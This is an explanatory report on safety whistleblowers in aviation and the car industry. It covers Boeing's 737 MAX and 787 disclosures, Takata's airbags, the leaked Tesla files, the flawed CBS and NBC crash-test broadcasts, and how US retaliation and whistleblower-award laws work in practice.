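The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the plug the previous September to reach damaged rivets, and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Boeing could produce no record of who had opened the plug. An anonymous commenter on an aviation news site, who appeared to have access to Boeing's records, had given much the same explanation eleven days after the accident. The commenter said staff had treated the job as opening the plug rather than removing it, so they had not created the record that would have triggered an inspection. The NTSB's preliminary report confirmed the missing bolts in February.

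Complaints about missing records were hard to dismiss after a missing record had led to the blowout, though the blowout did not prove that Barnett or Dean had been right about other parts. Employees seem to have noticed the change. The FAA received 126 whistle-blower reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Some of the increase probably reflects publicity rather than new hazards, and the totals do not show how many reports were accurate.

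Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, took his concerns to the FAA that January and testified to a Senate subcommittee in April. He alleged that workers on the 787 forced sections of fuselage together and left gaps wider than Boeing's limit of five thousandths of an inch, which could weaken the structure over decades of flying. He said 98.7% of the gaps he studied were too wide. He also said managers threatened him and moved him to another programme when he objected.

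Boeing called his claims about the structure inaccurate. It had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, several times its expected life, without finding fatigue. But Boeing had also stopped delivering the 787 for more than a year from 2021, largely because of such gaps, so the gaps were real and the dispute was about whether they were dangerous. The FAA opened an investigation but has announced no finding that the 787 is unsafe.

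In June 2024 Senate staff published the account of Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton. He alleged that the factory had lost track of as many as 400 defective 737 parts, some of which might be on aircraft, and that Boeing had moved parts out of sight before an FAA inspection. He had also complained to OSHA about retaliation. Boeing said that it was reviewing the claims and that it encouraged employees to speak up.

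*Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA later found hundreds of quality-system violations at Renton and at Spirit's Kansas factory. These findings support the general picture of a factory in trouble that Pierson and Mohawk had given six years apart. They do not establish Mohawk's most serious allegation, that Boeing hid parts from inspectors.

### What employees told the FAA's expert panel

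After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of companies that certify large airliners on the FAA's behalf, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* presented its findings in February 2024, seven weeks after the blowout.

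Boeing had several ways to report a hazard, and employees did not understand which to use or when. The company preferred Speak Up, a system it set up in 2019, but employees doubted that it kept them anonymous. Most would rather tell their manager, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded these reports or dealt with them systematically. People who made a report did not always learn the outcome.

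Managers could also end up investigating complaints from employees whose pay, promotion and discipline they decided, which made some employees hesitate to report hazards. Boeing had moved its authorised representatives into a separate reporting structure to protect them. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

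These findings come mainly from interviews, so they cannot show how many employees were afraid or how often retaliation occurred. But they closely match the 2016 survey, even though Boeing had worked on its safety culture for several years in between and provided a good deal of training.

A program in Washington state looked more promising. Boeing, a machinists' union and the FAA jointly run it, and employees can use it to report hazards confidentially and without punishment. The panel wanted it at every Boeing site. In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and promised to track each one. Panel members also testified to the Senate in April 2024, on the same day as Salehpour. In a statement for their hearing, Senator Cantwell's office called the panel's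 recommendations a catalyst for future aviation safety legislation. Accepting recommendations is easy, so a better test will be whether employees begin to trust the reporting channels.

### How the disclosures measure up

| Disclosure | Heard? | Corroborated? | Corrected? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives and engineers on MCAS, 2015–16 | No | Yes, by the crash investigations | Yes, by 2020 | No |
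| Pierson on the Renton factory, 2018 | No | Partly, by later FAA findings | Partly, after 2024 | No |
| Engineers who spoke to the Seattle Times, 2019 | Yes | Yes, by Boeing's records | Yes | Yes |
| Ewbank on synthetic airspeed, 2019 | Yes | Yes, on why Boeing rejected it | Partly | Yes |
| Barnett on the 787, from 2017 | Yes | Partly, by the FAA | Partly | Apparently |
| Dean on the bulkhead, 2022 | Not at first | Yes, by Spirit and Boeing | Yes | Apparently |
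| Anonymous commenter on the bolts, 2024 | Unclear | Yes, by the NTSB | Yes | Yes |
| Salehpour on the 787, 2024 | Yes | Only that gaps existed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mohawk on lost parts, 2024 | Yes | Not specifically | Unclear | Unclear |

The "yes" entries for 2019 make those disclosures look better than they should, because the MAX was already grounded or about to be and could not crash again while officials checked what the engineers had said. Ewbank's entry is "partly" because Congress later required Boeing to add a computed check on the angle of attack, which is related to, but not the same as, the system he wanted. Pierson's "no" for timeliness refers to the blowout, since the crashes had a different main cause.

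Barnett's and Dean's reports were easier to act on than Pierson's because an inspector can look for a missing part or a misdrilled hole. Pierson described a whole factory under strain. His warning was arguably more important, but it gave a reluctant executive nothing specific to repair.

### Prosecutors, shareholders and the FAA

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution if Boeing met certain conditions. In May 2024, four months after the blowout, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that this freed the department to prosecute, and that for a while the victims' families thought there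 might be a trial.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a first replacement deal between Boeing and the Department of Justice, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax, and the two sides negotiated another. The Department of Justice's *The Boeing Company* dates their non-prosecution agreement to 29 May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal reported. The appeal court ruled against the families in March 2026. It refused to rehear the case in May, according to Curley (2026) in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

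Shareholders have had mixed results in court. Boeing's directors settled a suit over the crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, after a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the shareholders' claim that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. The settlement also required Boeing to set up an ombudsman's office for employees doing delegated work. Shareholders later sued directors and officers over the failings that led to the blowout, but Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that the Delaware court dismissed the case. Passengers may learn more from their own lawsuits over the blowout. Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* describes more than a dozen in Washington state, where a retired judge will oversee the exchange of evidence. Demands for documents in similar cases exposed much of what Ford and GM knew.

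The FAA proposed a penalty of $3.1 million in September 2025, the most the law allowed, and Boeing paid it the following January. That is less than half an hour of the company's 2024 revenue. In one of the violations, Ryan notes, a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a 737 that did not meet the required standards. The penalty matters less to Boeing than the production limit the FAA imposed after the blowout, which held the company to 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025. The limit made poor quality expensive because Boeing could not complete sales of aircraft it was not allowed to build.

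### The Wisk lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in 2026 raises the same issues about an aircraft that has not yet entered service. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is developing a pilotless, four-passenger air taxi that it hopes to have flying commercially by 2030. According to AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026), former software engineering manager Briahna O'Neill alleges that Wisk fired her for reporting that its software had failed basic aviation testing requirements.

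Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, adds that Wisk allegedly cut FAA-required tests to meet a deadline for a 2025 flight. It still missed the deadline, according to the complaint. O'Neill says she made two internal reports. She filed one of them through Wisk's formal safety-reporting system 12 days before her job ended on 31 March 2025, according to Electrek's *Lawsuit claims Boeing-backed Wisk rushed eVTOL software testing*. O'Kane, in *Boeing-owned Wisk Aero accused of firing manager who raised safety concerns*, notes that Boeing declined to comment.

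These are allegations from one side of an employment dispute. The short interval before her departure is consistent with retaliation, but also with a dismissal that managers had already planned. If her account is accurate, Wisk received her reports but did not heed them. Unlike the engineers who questioned MCAS, she has made her concerns public years before the aircraft is due to carry passengers, and the FAA can still demand the test records before it certifies the software.

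## What do journalists add, and when do they get it wrong?

The engineers who explained MCAS to the Seattle Times could each describe part of the problem, and the newspaper put the parts together. A reporter can interview employees who do not know about one another and check whether their accounts match, as NPR's reporters did with their two Challenger sources. She can also collect documents, keep a source's name out of print and put the allegations to the company. Publication makes it harder for a regulator to stay silent. Reporters used these methods on Takata's airbags and on a large leak of Tesla's internal files. Two television programmes, about the Audi 5000 and General Motors pickup trucks, went wrong largely because they did not tell viewers that the demonstrations they showed were rigged.

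### Takata's scrapyard tests

An airbag fills with gas when a propellant burns inside a steel canister called an inflator. If the propellant burns too fast, the canister bursts and throws metal at the people in the car. Around 2000, the Japanese supplier Takata began selling inflators that used ammonium nitrate. The compound made them smaller and cheaper, but heat and moisture make it more volatile. Mark Lillie, a former Takata engineer, told the New York Times that Takata chose it because of cost. He had raised concerns in the late 1990s without success, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag led to a deadly crisis* (2016). In the same article, the head chemist at Autoliv, a rival supplier, said his team saw the danger as soon as it took Takata's product apart. As a competitor, he had reasons to criticize Takata, but he had reached Lillie's conclusion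 from outside the company.

In November 2014 the Times published a more serious allegation. Two unnamed former employees said that Takata had secretly tested inflators in the summer of 2004, after an airbag ruptured in a Honda in Alabama. Staff did the work at the company's American headquarters after hours, at weekends and on holidays, according to Just Auto's summary. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015) adds that they tested 50 inflators from scrapyards and that two cracked. Engineers had begun to design possible fixes when executives stopped the tests. CNNMoney (2014) reported that the executives ordered technicians to delete the data and throw away the inflators. Honda issued the first recall of cars with Takata airbags in November 2008, four years after the alleged tests.

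Takata replied within about a week. In IndustryWeek's *Takata Denies Cover-up of 'Secret' Faulty Airbag Tests* (2014), the company denied testing inflators in 2004 or covering anything up. According to Gardner Business Media's *Takata Disputes Report of Secret Airbag Tests*, Takata said it ran tests that year on a different problem, the tearing of airbags, at NHTSA's request and gave the agency the results. Takata told the International Business Times that the newspaper had confused "multiple events occurring at different times and for different purposes."

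The two sources may have been remembering later tests. Takata did test inflators from salvage yards after three ruptures in 2007, and people recalling events from a decade earlier could get the year wrong. But Takata described those tests to NHTSA in a letter, whereas the sources remembered an order to destroy the evidence.

Documents that came out later made the sources easier to believe. The Anchorage Daily News' *Takata emails show brash exchanges about data tampering* (2016) describes emails in which an employee wrote "Happy Manipulating!!!" to a colleague and suggested using thick and thin lines on a graph to draw attention away from inflators that behaved differently from the rest. In 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay a $25 million fine and $975 million in restitution. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, it admitted giving carmakers false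 test data from about 2000 to 2015 and knowing from the start that some inflators had ruptured in tests. Its executives called the removal of bad results "XX-ing". In February 2005, about half a year after the alleged scrapyard tests, one of them wrote that they had "no choice" but to send a customer manipulated data.

However, falsifying reports to customers is different from deleting the results of scrapyard tests. According to a later Senate Commerce Committee report, former employees also accused an executive of ordering the destruction of failed airbag parts in 2000 and 2004. The public evidence that the 2004 tests took place still seems to rest on former employees' memories.

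The Times article raised the question of whether Takata had deceived people, though it did not prompt NHTSA's investigation, which began in June 2014. Fred Upton, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted to know whether somebody had concealed the danger or failed to understand it, according to the Ripon Advance's *Upton says answers needed about Takata air bag defects*. When reporters asked further questions, Takata gave contradictory answers. After Honda said it planned to drop Takata as a supplier, Takata's top safety official told a news conference that its engineers had not manipulated data. Its American spokesman then told the Times that the company did not dispute the manipulation, only its connection to the recalls, according to Just Auto's *Reports claim Takata manipulated test results back to 2000*.

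Fortune (2016) reported that in November 2015 NHTSA and Takata agreed that every ammonium nitrate inflator would eventually have to be recalled unless Takata could show it was safe in the long term. By then the airbags had killed at least eight people. The two former employees had waited ten years to speak, so their disclosure came too late for most of those victims.

### The Tesla Files

In May 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt published its first articles based on more than 23,000 internal Tesla files, about 100 gigabytes. It attributed the files to several informants. The best known is Łukasz Krupski, a former service technician. WeMoral's *Whistleblower reveals 100 Gigabytes of Tesla Files* names him as the source.

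The files listed thousands of complaints about Tesla's driver assistance systems, which steer and brake under the driver's supervision. InsideEVs' *Tesla Files* reports about 2,400 complaints of unintended acceleration and 1,500 of braking problems, with 1,000 crashes, between 2015 and March 2022. In 383 cases, drivers reported that the car had braked for no reason. The files also contained instructions for employees to share Tesla's findings on those complaints with customers only in conversation, and not to copy the report into an email or text message or leave it in a voicemail.

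A team of 13 journalists worked on the material, according to electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* (2023). They checked it in several ways:

- **Forensics.** The newspaper gave the data to the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a German research centre, which found no sign that anyone had doctored or fabricated them.
- **Customers.** Reporters contacted people who had complained. A Californian doctor, whose Tesla she said had accelerated into two concrete pillars, told them that the company "never sent emails, everything was always oral," as CleanTechnica's *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt* (2023) quotes her. Her experience matched the instructions in the files.
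- **The source's own story.** Krupski's account depended on how much an ordinary employee could see in Tesla's systems. In *The Tesla Files*, their book about the investigation, the reporters describe finding a setting in the source code that made entries "Viewable by All Users". They took it as confirmation until they noticed that it applied only to comments. They were then back to needing a Tesla insider who could confirm what he had told them.
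- **The company.** Handelsblatt sent Tesla questions on 10 May. Six days later Tesla asked for copies of the material and told the newspaper to delete it, according to SlashGear's *Former Tesla Employee Accused Of Leaking Thousands Of Company Files*. Its lawyers also tried to prevent publication.

Tesla's reply was useful evidence because, by complaining of stolen data, the company more or less conceded that the data were its own. Before any article appeared, Tesla had also suggested that a former service technician was responsible, which shows how little a newspaper can do to protect a source whose employer can work out who had access.

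The leak also exposed the names of more than 100,000 current and former employees, along with salaries, customers' bank details and Elon Musk's social security number, according to Teslarati's *“Tesla files” leak being eyed by authorities for potential data privacy violations*. That gave data protection authorities a reason to act, whatever the files revealed about the cars. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported in *Tesla private data leak* (2023) that by June the Dutch authority had received a report of the breach and Tesla was under investigation in Germany.

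The effect on car safety is harder to trace. NHTSA was already investigating Tesla's Autopilot when the articles appeared, and that inquiry led Tesla to recall about two million American cars in December 2023 to make the system check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, but the plaintiffs had sued before the leak. The recall and the verdict might both have happened without Krupski. The articles clearly did bring forward more witnesses, including relatives of people who had died in Teslas.

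### CBS and the Audi 5000

On 23 November 1986, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a 17-minute report on the Audi 5000, a German saloon whose owners said it shot forward even with a foot on the brake. Six people described their accidents, including Kristi Bradosky, whose Audi had crushed her six-year-old son against the back wall of the garage. Viewers also saw an Audi's accelerator pedal move down by itself.

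*Lurching Into Reverse* (Farrell, 1998) explains that the pedal moved because William Rosenbluth, a consultant to people suing Audi, had drilled a hole in the transmission and piped fluid into it. Rosenbluth said the programme's makers knew this, but they did not tell viewers. They also left out the police report on the Bradosky accident, in which an officer wrote that her foot had slipped off the brake and onto the accelerator. The producer, Allan Maraynes, replied that Bradosky denied having said so, and that the footage was obviously of a test. Her denial was a good reason to report both versions, and viewers were unlikely to guess that the transmission had been drilled.

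NHTSA ordered an independent study in October 1987, partly to settle the public controversy. Government engineers examined ten models, and *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The engineers could make an older Audi's transmission open the throttle only by deliberately breaking parts and pressurising it, and they found no plausible way for this to happen on the road without leaving evidence. Audi had changed the linkage for the 1984 models so that the transmission could no longer move the throttle, but the rate of complaints did not fall.

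The brake test was even stronger evidence, because it showed that the cars would have stopped if the drivers had been braking. The testers held a 1984 Audi at full throttle for two seconds, then pressed the brake with 60 pounds of force. The car stopped in about 15 feet with the throttle still open, compared with 14 feet with it closed.

Audi's design may still have contributed. Pollard and Sussman found that the models with the most complaints had pedals that were easy to confuse, for instance because they were close together or felt alike. A faulty idle control on some Audis could also make the car surge for up to two seconds, which might startle a driver into stamping on the wrong pedal. Audi replaced that part in a recall. It also fitted a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake, and complaints dropped sharply.

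The CBS broadcast may have hastened the introduction of the lock, and it helped create the controversy that led to the study. But it drew attention to the transmission, when the cheap remedy was to change the pedals and the gear lever. Audi's American sales fell from 74,061 in 1985 to an average of 14,000 a year in the early 1990s. CBS reported the study's findings in 1989 but never retracted its original story.

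### NBC and the General Motors trucks

NBC's error was smaller, and the hazard it reported was much better established. According to Jalopnik's *Your GM Pickup Could Explode And Kill You*, GM wanted its pickups to hold 40 gallons of fuel for marketing reasons, and could fit that much only with two long tanks, one on each side. On 17 November 1992, *Dateline NBC* spent most of a 15-minute segment on the evidence that these tanks caught fire in crashes, including more than 100 lawsuits. It then showed 55 seconds of crash tests, ending with a truck in flames.

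The testers had strapped model-rocket engines to the trucks to make sparks, and NBC did not say so. Reason (1993) reports that they had also overfilled one tank and fitted it with a non-standard cap that came off on impact. It credits a tip to the editor of *Popular Hot Rodding* with exposing the test. GM found the wrecked trucks in a salvage yard, obtained a fire department's video, and sued NBC on 8 February 1993. The next day NBC apologised on air and agreed to pay GM $2 million.

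The rockets may not have lit the fire. *The Inside Edition of ‘GM v. NBC’* (1993), a media lawyer's column in the New York Law Journal, summarises an inquiry that NBC commissioned from two law firms. The consultants who ran the test said a broken headlamp had ignited the petrol. They had an obvious interest in that answer, but the law firms thought the video appeared to support it. The firms also saw petrol leaking from a small hole in the tank, although GM said its X-rays showed no hole.

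By then these details hardly mattered to the public. GM's lawsuit turned press coverage from its tanks to NBC's rockets, even though days earlier a Georgia jury had awarded $105.2 million to the family of Shannon Moseley, who died when his GM pickup caught fire. The Pew Research Center's *NBC’s Believability Burned* (1993) found that the public trusted NBC News less after its admission. In December 1994 the Transportation Department settled its own investigation of the trucks. GM paid for about $51 million of safety programmes and recalled no trucks. The broadcast may not have affected that decision, but it gave GM a much easier subject to discuss than the tanks.

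### Checks that would have caught the errors

Both broadcasts would have been weaker but defensible if the producers had asked the testers how they got the result and then told viewers. CBS would have had to explain how the hole a man drilled in the transmission could occur in an ordinary car, and it had no explanation. NBC could have dropped its test, since the lawsuits were enough to support its case.

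The producers also had, or could easily have obtained, evidence against their stories. WardsAuto notes that independent tests showed early on that an Audi at full throttle would not move if the driver pressed the brake firmly, and a reporter could have repeated this test in a car park. NBC's testers crashed a second truck, also fitted with rockets, and it did not catch fire.

A complaint about a story needs to reach someone who did not work on it. GM's letters of complaint gave NBC another chance to correct its story, but the first four went only to a producer. The network's lawyers did not learn about the rockets until ten weeks after the broadcast.

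A leaked document can be genuine and still contain a mistaken claim, so journalists need to check both the document and the claim. The Fraunhofer Institute could test whether Tesla's complaint records were authentic, but not whether the cars had accelerated by themselves. Audi drivers had made the same complaint, many of them sincerely, and most were probably wrong. Publicity also increases the number of complaints. Pollard and Sussman found that once the media had popularised "sudden acceleration", people began to use the term for sticking throttles and other faults. To find out whether Tesla's 2,400 complaints point to a defect, an investigator would need the data recorded by the cars and the complaint rates for comparable models. Dowie's Pinto article similarly combined genuine test records with a death toll that was far too high.

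The Takata sources described dates and events that nobody else could confirm. Two matching accounts are stronger evidence than one, but former colleagues may have discussed their memories for years. A scrapyard receipt or an email from the summer of 2004 would have rebutted Takata's claim that the sources had confused two sets of tests.

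## Does the law protect car and aircraft workers who report hazards?

US law forbids car and aircraft companies from punishing workers who report safety problems to their employer or the government, but the protection is hard to use. Between 2018 and 2023, OSHA, which investigates these cases, closed 484 retaliation claims under the aviation law and upheld 13. It closed 33 under the motor vehicle law and upheld none. NHTSA can pay car industry insiders a share of a large penalty that results from their information, but the FAA has no such programme for aircraft workers. NASA runs a confidential reporting system that pilots and mechanics use heavily, but it does little for people who design and build aircraft.

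### Which reports the law protects

The law forbids retaliation for protected disclosures, and whether a disclosure qualifies depends on its subject and who receives it. Congress set the rules for aviation in the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (2000), known as AIR21. At first the law covered only airlines and their contractors, so a manufacturer's employees had to argue that their company was an airline's contractor. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed aviation reforms including new whistle-blower protections, as Claims Journal's *Congress Set to Boost FAA Oversight of New Planes* (2020) reported. AIR21 now also covers companies that design or build aircraft under an FAA certificate. The *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)* gave car workers similar protection in 2012.

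The current texts, which OSHA publishes, differ in several ways:

| | Aviation (AIR21) | Motor vehicles (MAP-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Airlines, aircraft designers and manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers | Vehicle makers, part suppliers and dealerships |
| Subject of the report | A violation, or alleged violation, of aviation safety law | Any vehicle defect, or a breach of safety standards or reporting duties |
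| Recipient | The employer or the federal government | The employer or the Department of Transportation |
| Refusing to take part in a violation | Not mentioned | Protected |
| Deadline for a claim | 90 days | 180 days |
| Jury trial if the case stalls | No | Yes, after 210 days |

The law protects a car worker who reports a defect even if the vehicle meets every federal standard, as the early Pinto did, but an aviation worker has to report a violation to be protected. She doesn't have to be right about the violation, but she may have no protection if she only asks whether a lawful design is dangerous. Boeing employees raised their early doubts about MCAS in roughly this way.

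Neither law mentions journalists. AIR21 protects complaints like those John Barnett made to his managers and the FAA, but not interviews like those he gave to reporters. If a worker goes to both a regulator and a newspaper, her report to the regulator is still protected, but her employer can say it dismissed her for talking to the newspaper.

Both laws also exclude workers who deliberately break a safety rule on their own initiative. An inspector who passed bad parts on his manager's orders can still claim protection.

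### From complaint to appeal

Suppose the engineer in the brake line example sends the original test results to NHTSA, and three weeks later her manager moves her to a job with no duties. Her disclosure qualifies for protection because she reported a defect to NHTSA, which is part of the Department of Transportation. She has 180 days to file a complaint with OSHA.

She must then show that the company knew or suspected that she had reported the hazard. The better she hid her identity, the harder it is to prove retaliation if the company guessed correctly that she was the source.

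She also has to show that the company punished her. Both laws cover the terms and conditions of a job as well as dismissal and pay, so being left with no real duties on full salary may count. GM argued otherwise in Courtland Kelley's case, under Michigan's law. Her disclosure must also have been a "contributing factor" in the decision, though it need not be the main reason. The three-week gap would help her show that connection.

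The company can still win by proving that it would have moved her anyway. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that one side's account be more likely than the other's. Ford's evidence about Harley Copp's absences and poor work is typical of what a company would offer.

OSHA is supposed to finish investigating within 60 days. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it orders the company to restore her old job with back pay, compensate her for other losses and, if she asks, pay her legal costs. Neither law provides for punitive damages. Either side has 30 days after OSHA's decision to request a hearing at the Labor Department, which must issue a final order within 120 days of the hearing's end. The loser then has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

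Asking for a hearing is not supposed to delay a fired worker's return to work. But Lee (2025), writing for the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group, complains in *NWC Launches Campaign to Close Loophole in Aviation Whistleblower Safety* that companies like Boeing can avoid reinstating workers while their cases go through the courts. The loophole probably exists because AIR21 gives courts clear power to enforce the final order but not the preliminary one.

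If the Labor Department has not made a final decision after 210 days, a car worker can start the case over in federal court and ask for a jury. Aircraft workers do not have this option under AIR21. Barnett's claim was still open when he died, more than seven years after he filed it.

Congress made retaliation somewhat riskier for aviation employers in 2024 by adding civil penalties of up to $1.2 million, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

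### How claims end

OSHA's latest published figures for each law cover the fiscal year ending in September 2023. Because the yearly numbers are small, the table also gives six-year totals.

| Outcome | Aviation, 2023 | Aviation, 2018–23 | Motor vehicles, 2018–23 | All laws OSHA enforces, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2 | 13 (3%) | 0 | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 9 | 81 (17%) | 8 | 4,570 (24%) |
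| Dismissed | 43 | 330 (68%) | 18 | 10,808 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 12 | 60 (12%) | 3 | 3,097 (16%) |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 0 | 4 | 325 (2%) |
| **Total** | **66** | **484** | **33** | **19,003** |

The first row alone understates workers' chances, because a company facing a strong claim has good reason to settle. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, and by that measure about one in five aviation claims succeeded. The figures also leave out workers who lost at OSHA but won at a later hearing. Some of the dismissed claims were presumably weak, filed late or not covered by the law, so the table cannot show how often companies retaliate without penalty.

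Car workers rarely use their law. OSHA opened 21 motor vehicle cases in the six years, compared with 417 in aviation. Perhaps few car workers suffer retaliation, but it is also possible that few have heard of the law or expect it to help them.

In practice, OSHA takes much longer than the 60-day limit. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reported that in 2018 the agency took an average of 272 days to decide a complaint. According to OSHA's budget request for 2027, in the 2025 fiscal year it received 14,125 complaints under all its laws, opened 3,352 cases and completed 3,245 investigations. Its pending cases had been open for an average of 151 days, down from more than 180 a year earlier. That is progress, but the average covers unfinished cases, so the typical case takes longer. It also excludes hearings and appeals.

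OSHA achieved this with fewer people. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the agency's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The budget request would move 38 of those posts, along with the aviation and motor vehicle cases, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep only complaints under the general workplace safety law. The change could help if the new office learns the work quickly, but aviation and car workers would have to rely on it before it has been tested.

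### Why a late remedy may not persuade anyone to speak

Suppose an aircraft inspector earns $80,000 a year and expects that reporting a hazard will cost her three years' pay, or $240,000. If she has a one-in-five chance of recovering all of it, her claim is worth about $48,000 on average. Good evidence would improve her odds, but a settlement might repay only part of her loss. Any money would arrive after she needed it for expenses such as her mortgage, and it might not restore her reputation with other employers.

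OSHA warns in its budget request that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards because they fear that the agency will take too long to investigate retaliation.

Many workers who consider reporting a hazard care most about whether it will do any good, and a faster remedy for retaliation would not address that. A retaliation claim is about whether the company mistreated the worker, so the hazard may get no attention. In aviation cases the Labor Department must at least notify the FAA of the allegations, but the motor vehicle law does not require it to notify NHTSA.

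### Paying car industry insiders

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 offers insiders money for evidence rather than compensation for retaliation. Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024) explains that NHTSA can pay employees and contractors of vehicle makers, part suppliers and dealerships between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information leads to, if the total collected exceeds $1 million. The information must be new to the agency and concern a problem likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

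NHTSA paid Hyundai engineer Kim Gwang-ho $24.3 million before it published detailed rules for its whistleblower program in the Federal Register (2024). The rules took effect in January 2025, but the agency delayed enforcing them until 20 March while new officials reviewed them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025).

The share applies only to money the government collects under the vehicle safety law. If Kim's 30% had applied to the full $210 million NHTSA announced, he would have received $63 million. The rules also exclude compensation for victims and fines under other laws, such as the one against wire fraud. An insider who exposed a case like Takata's would therefore get nothing from the criminal fine or the restitution. Lawyers for whistle-blowers objected that an informant's reward should not depend on which law prosecutors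 choose. NHTSA acknowledged the concern but said Congress had left it no choice.

NHTSA also kept the power to pay nothing, even to someone who meets every condition. The agency says it needs this discretion for rare cases and that potential informants should not worry about it. They might still worry, because the rules set no deadline for a decision and the agency has no dedicated whistle-blower office.

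An informant must first use the company's internal reporting channel if it has one that protects employees from retaliation. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 30172* (2020) excuses anyone who reasonably believes that an internal report would bring retaliation or that the company already knows about the problem. NHTSA can also waive the requirement for good cause. Carmakers and suppliers argued hardest about internal reporting. The suppliers' association MEMA wanted informants to go to the manufacturer first in every case, and Hyundai wanted them to wait for a set period before contacting NHTSA. The agency refused, pointing out that a company can fix a defect just as quickly when the regulator knows about it. Kim would have met the requirement because, by his account, he had gone to Hyundai's auditors first.

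The award programme protects an informant's identity better than a retaliation claim does. NHTSA's staff may not release information that could reasonably reveal who an informant is, with some exceptions. When a worker files a retaliation claim, the Labor Department has to tell the employer about it, including the substance of the evidence. However, the legal guarantee of confidentiality covers only informants whose information meets the test of serious risk, and a worker who finds a suspicious part may not know whether it could kill someone until NHTSA has investigated. The agency says it generally intends to protect informants whose information falls short of the test too, but the law does not require it to.

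To qualify for an award, informants must report to NHTSA themselves, though they may also speak to journalists. One law firm, citing a Takata informant who had talked to reporters, asked NHTSA to accept information that reached it through the media. NHTSA replied that it might never be able to contact an anonymous source.

### Should aviation have awards too?

*Air travel could be much safer with an aviation whistleblower program* (2022), an opinion piece in Fortune, cited Kim's case and urged Congress to create an award programme and a whistle-blower office at the FAA. Congress created neither when it renewed the FAA's powers in May 2024, but it did change other protections for whistle-blowers (Schweller, 2024, *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*).

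Supporters of awards have a good case on incentives. An award can make up for a lost career, which back pay cannot, and the prospect of one helps a worker find a lawyer. Awards also pay workers for evidence about the hazard itself. Lawyers who represent informants made most of these points to NHTSA, and their arguments can be right even though they earn money from awards.

The car industry's objections to paying informants would apply equally to aviation. Awards may encourage people to bypass internal channels that could fix a problem sooner, and MEMA doubted that informants without first-hand knowledge could judge whether a hazard was real. NHTSA's conditions address much of this by requiring internal reporting in ordinary cases and denying awards to informants who knowingly lie, who can also be prosecuted.

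A harder problem is that the FAA collects little in penalties. Boeing's penalty after the door plug blowout was $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, so an award under NHTSA's formula would have been between $310,000 and $930,000, perhaps shared among several informants. The FAA also limited 737 production, but that raised no money for awards. Copying the car programme without raising aviation penalties would therefore achieve little.

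Awards also favour late disclosures over early ones. If a Boeing employee had persuaded the FAA to re-examine MCAS in 2016, and the company had redesigned it before the first delivery, there might have been no penalty and so no award. In principle, an informant could gain by waiting for a violation to grow. An aviation programme could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for information that leads to a safety correction, whether or not the FAA fines anyone. Otherwise, awards would mainly help expose concealed violations after the harm or the lie has happened.

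### Confidential reports to NASA

Aviation also has a reporting system that encourages people to speak without relying on money or lawsuits. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, traces the system to a TWA crash in 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The FAA asked NASA to collect such reports because pilots would hesitate to trust an agency that could also punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

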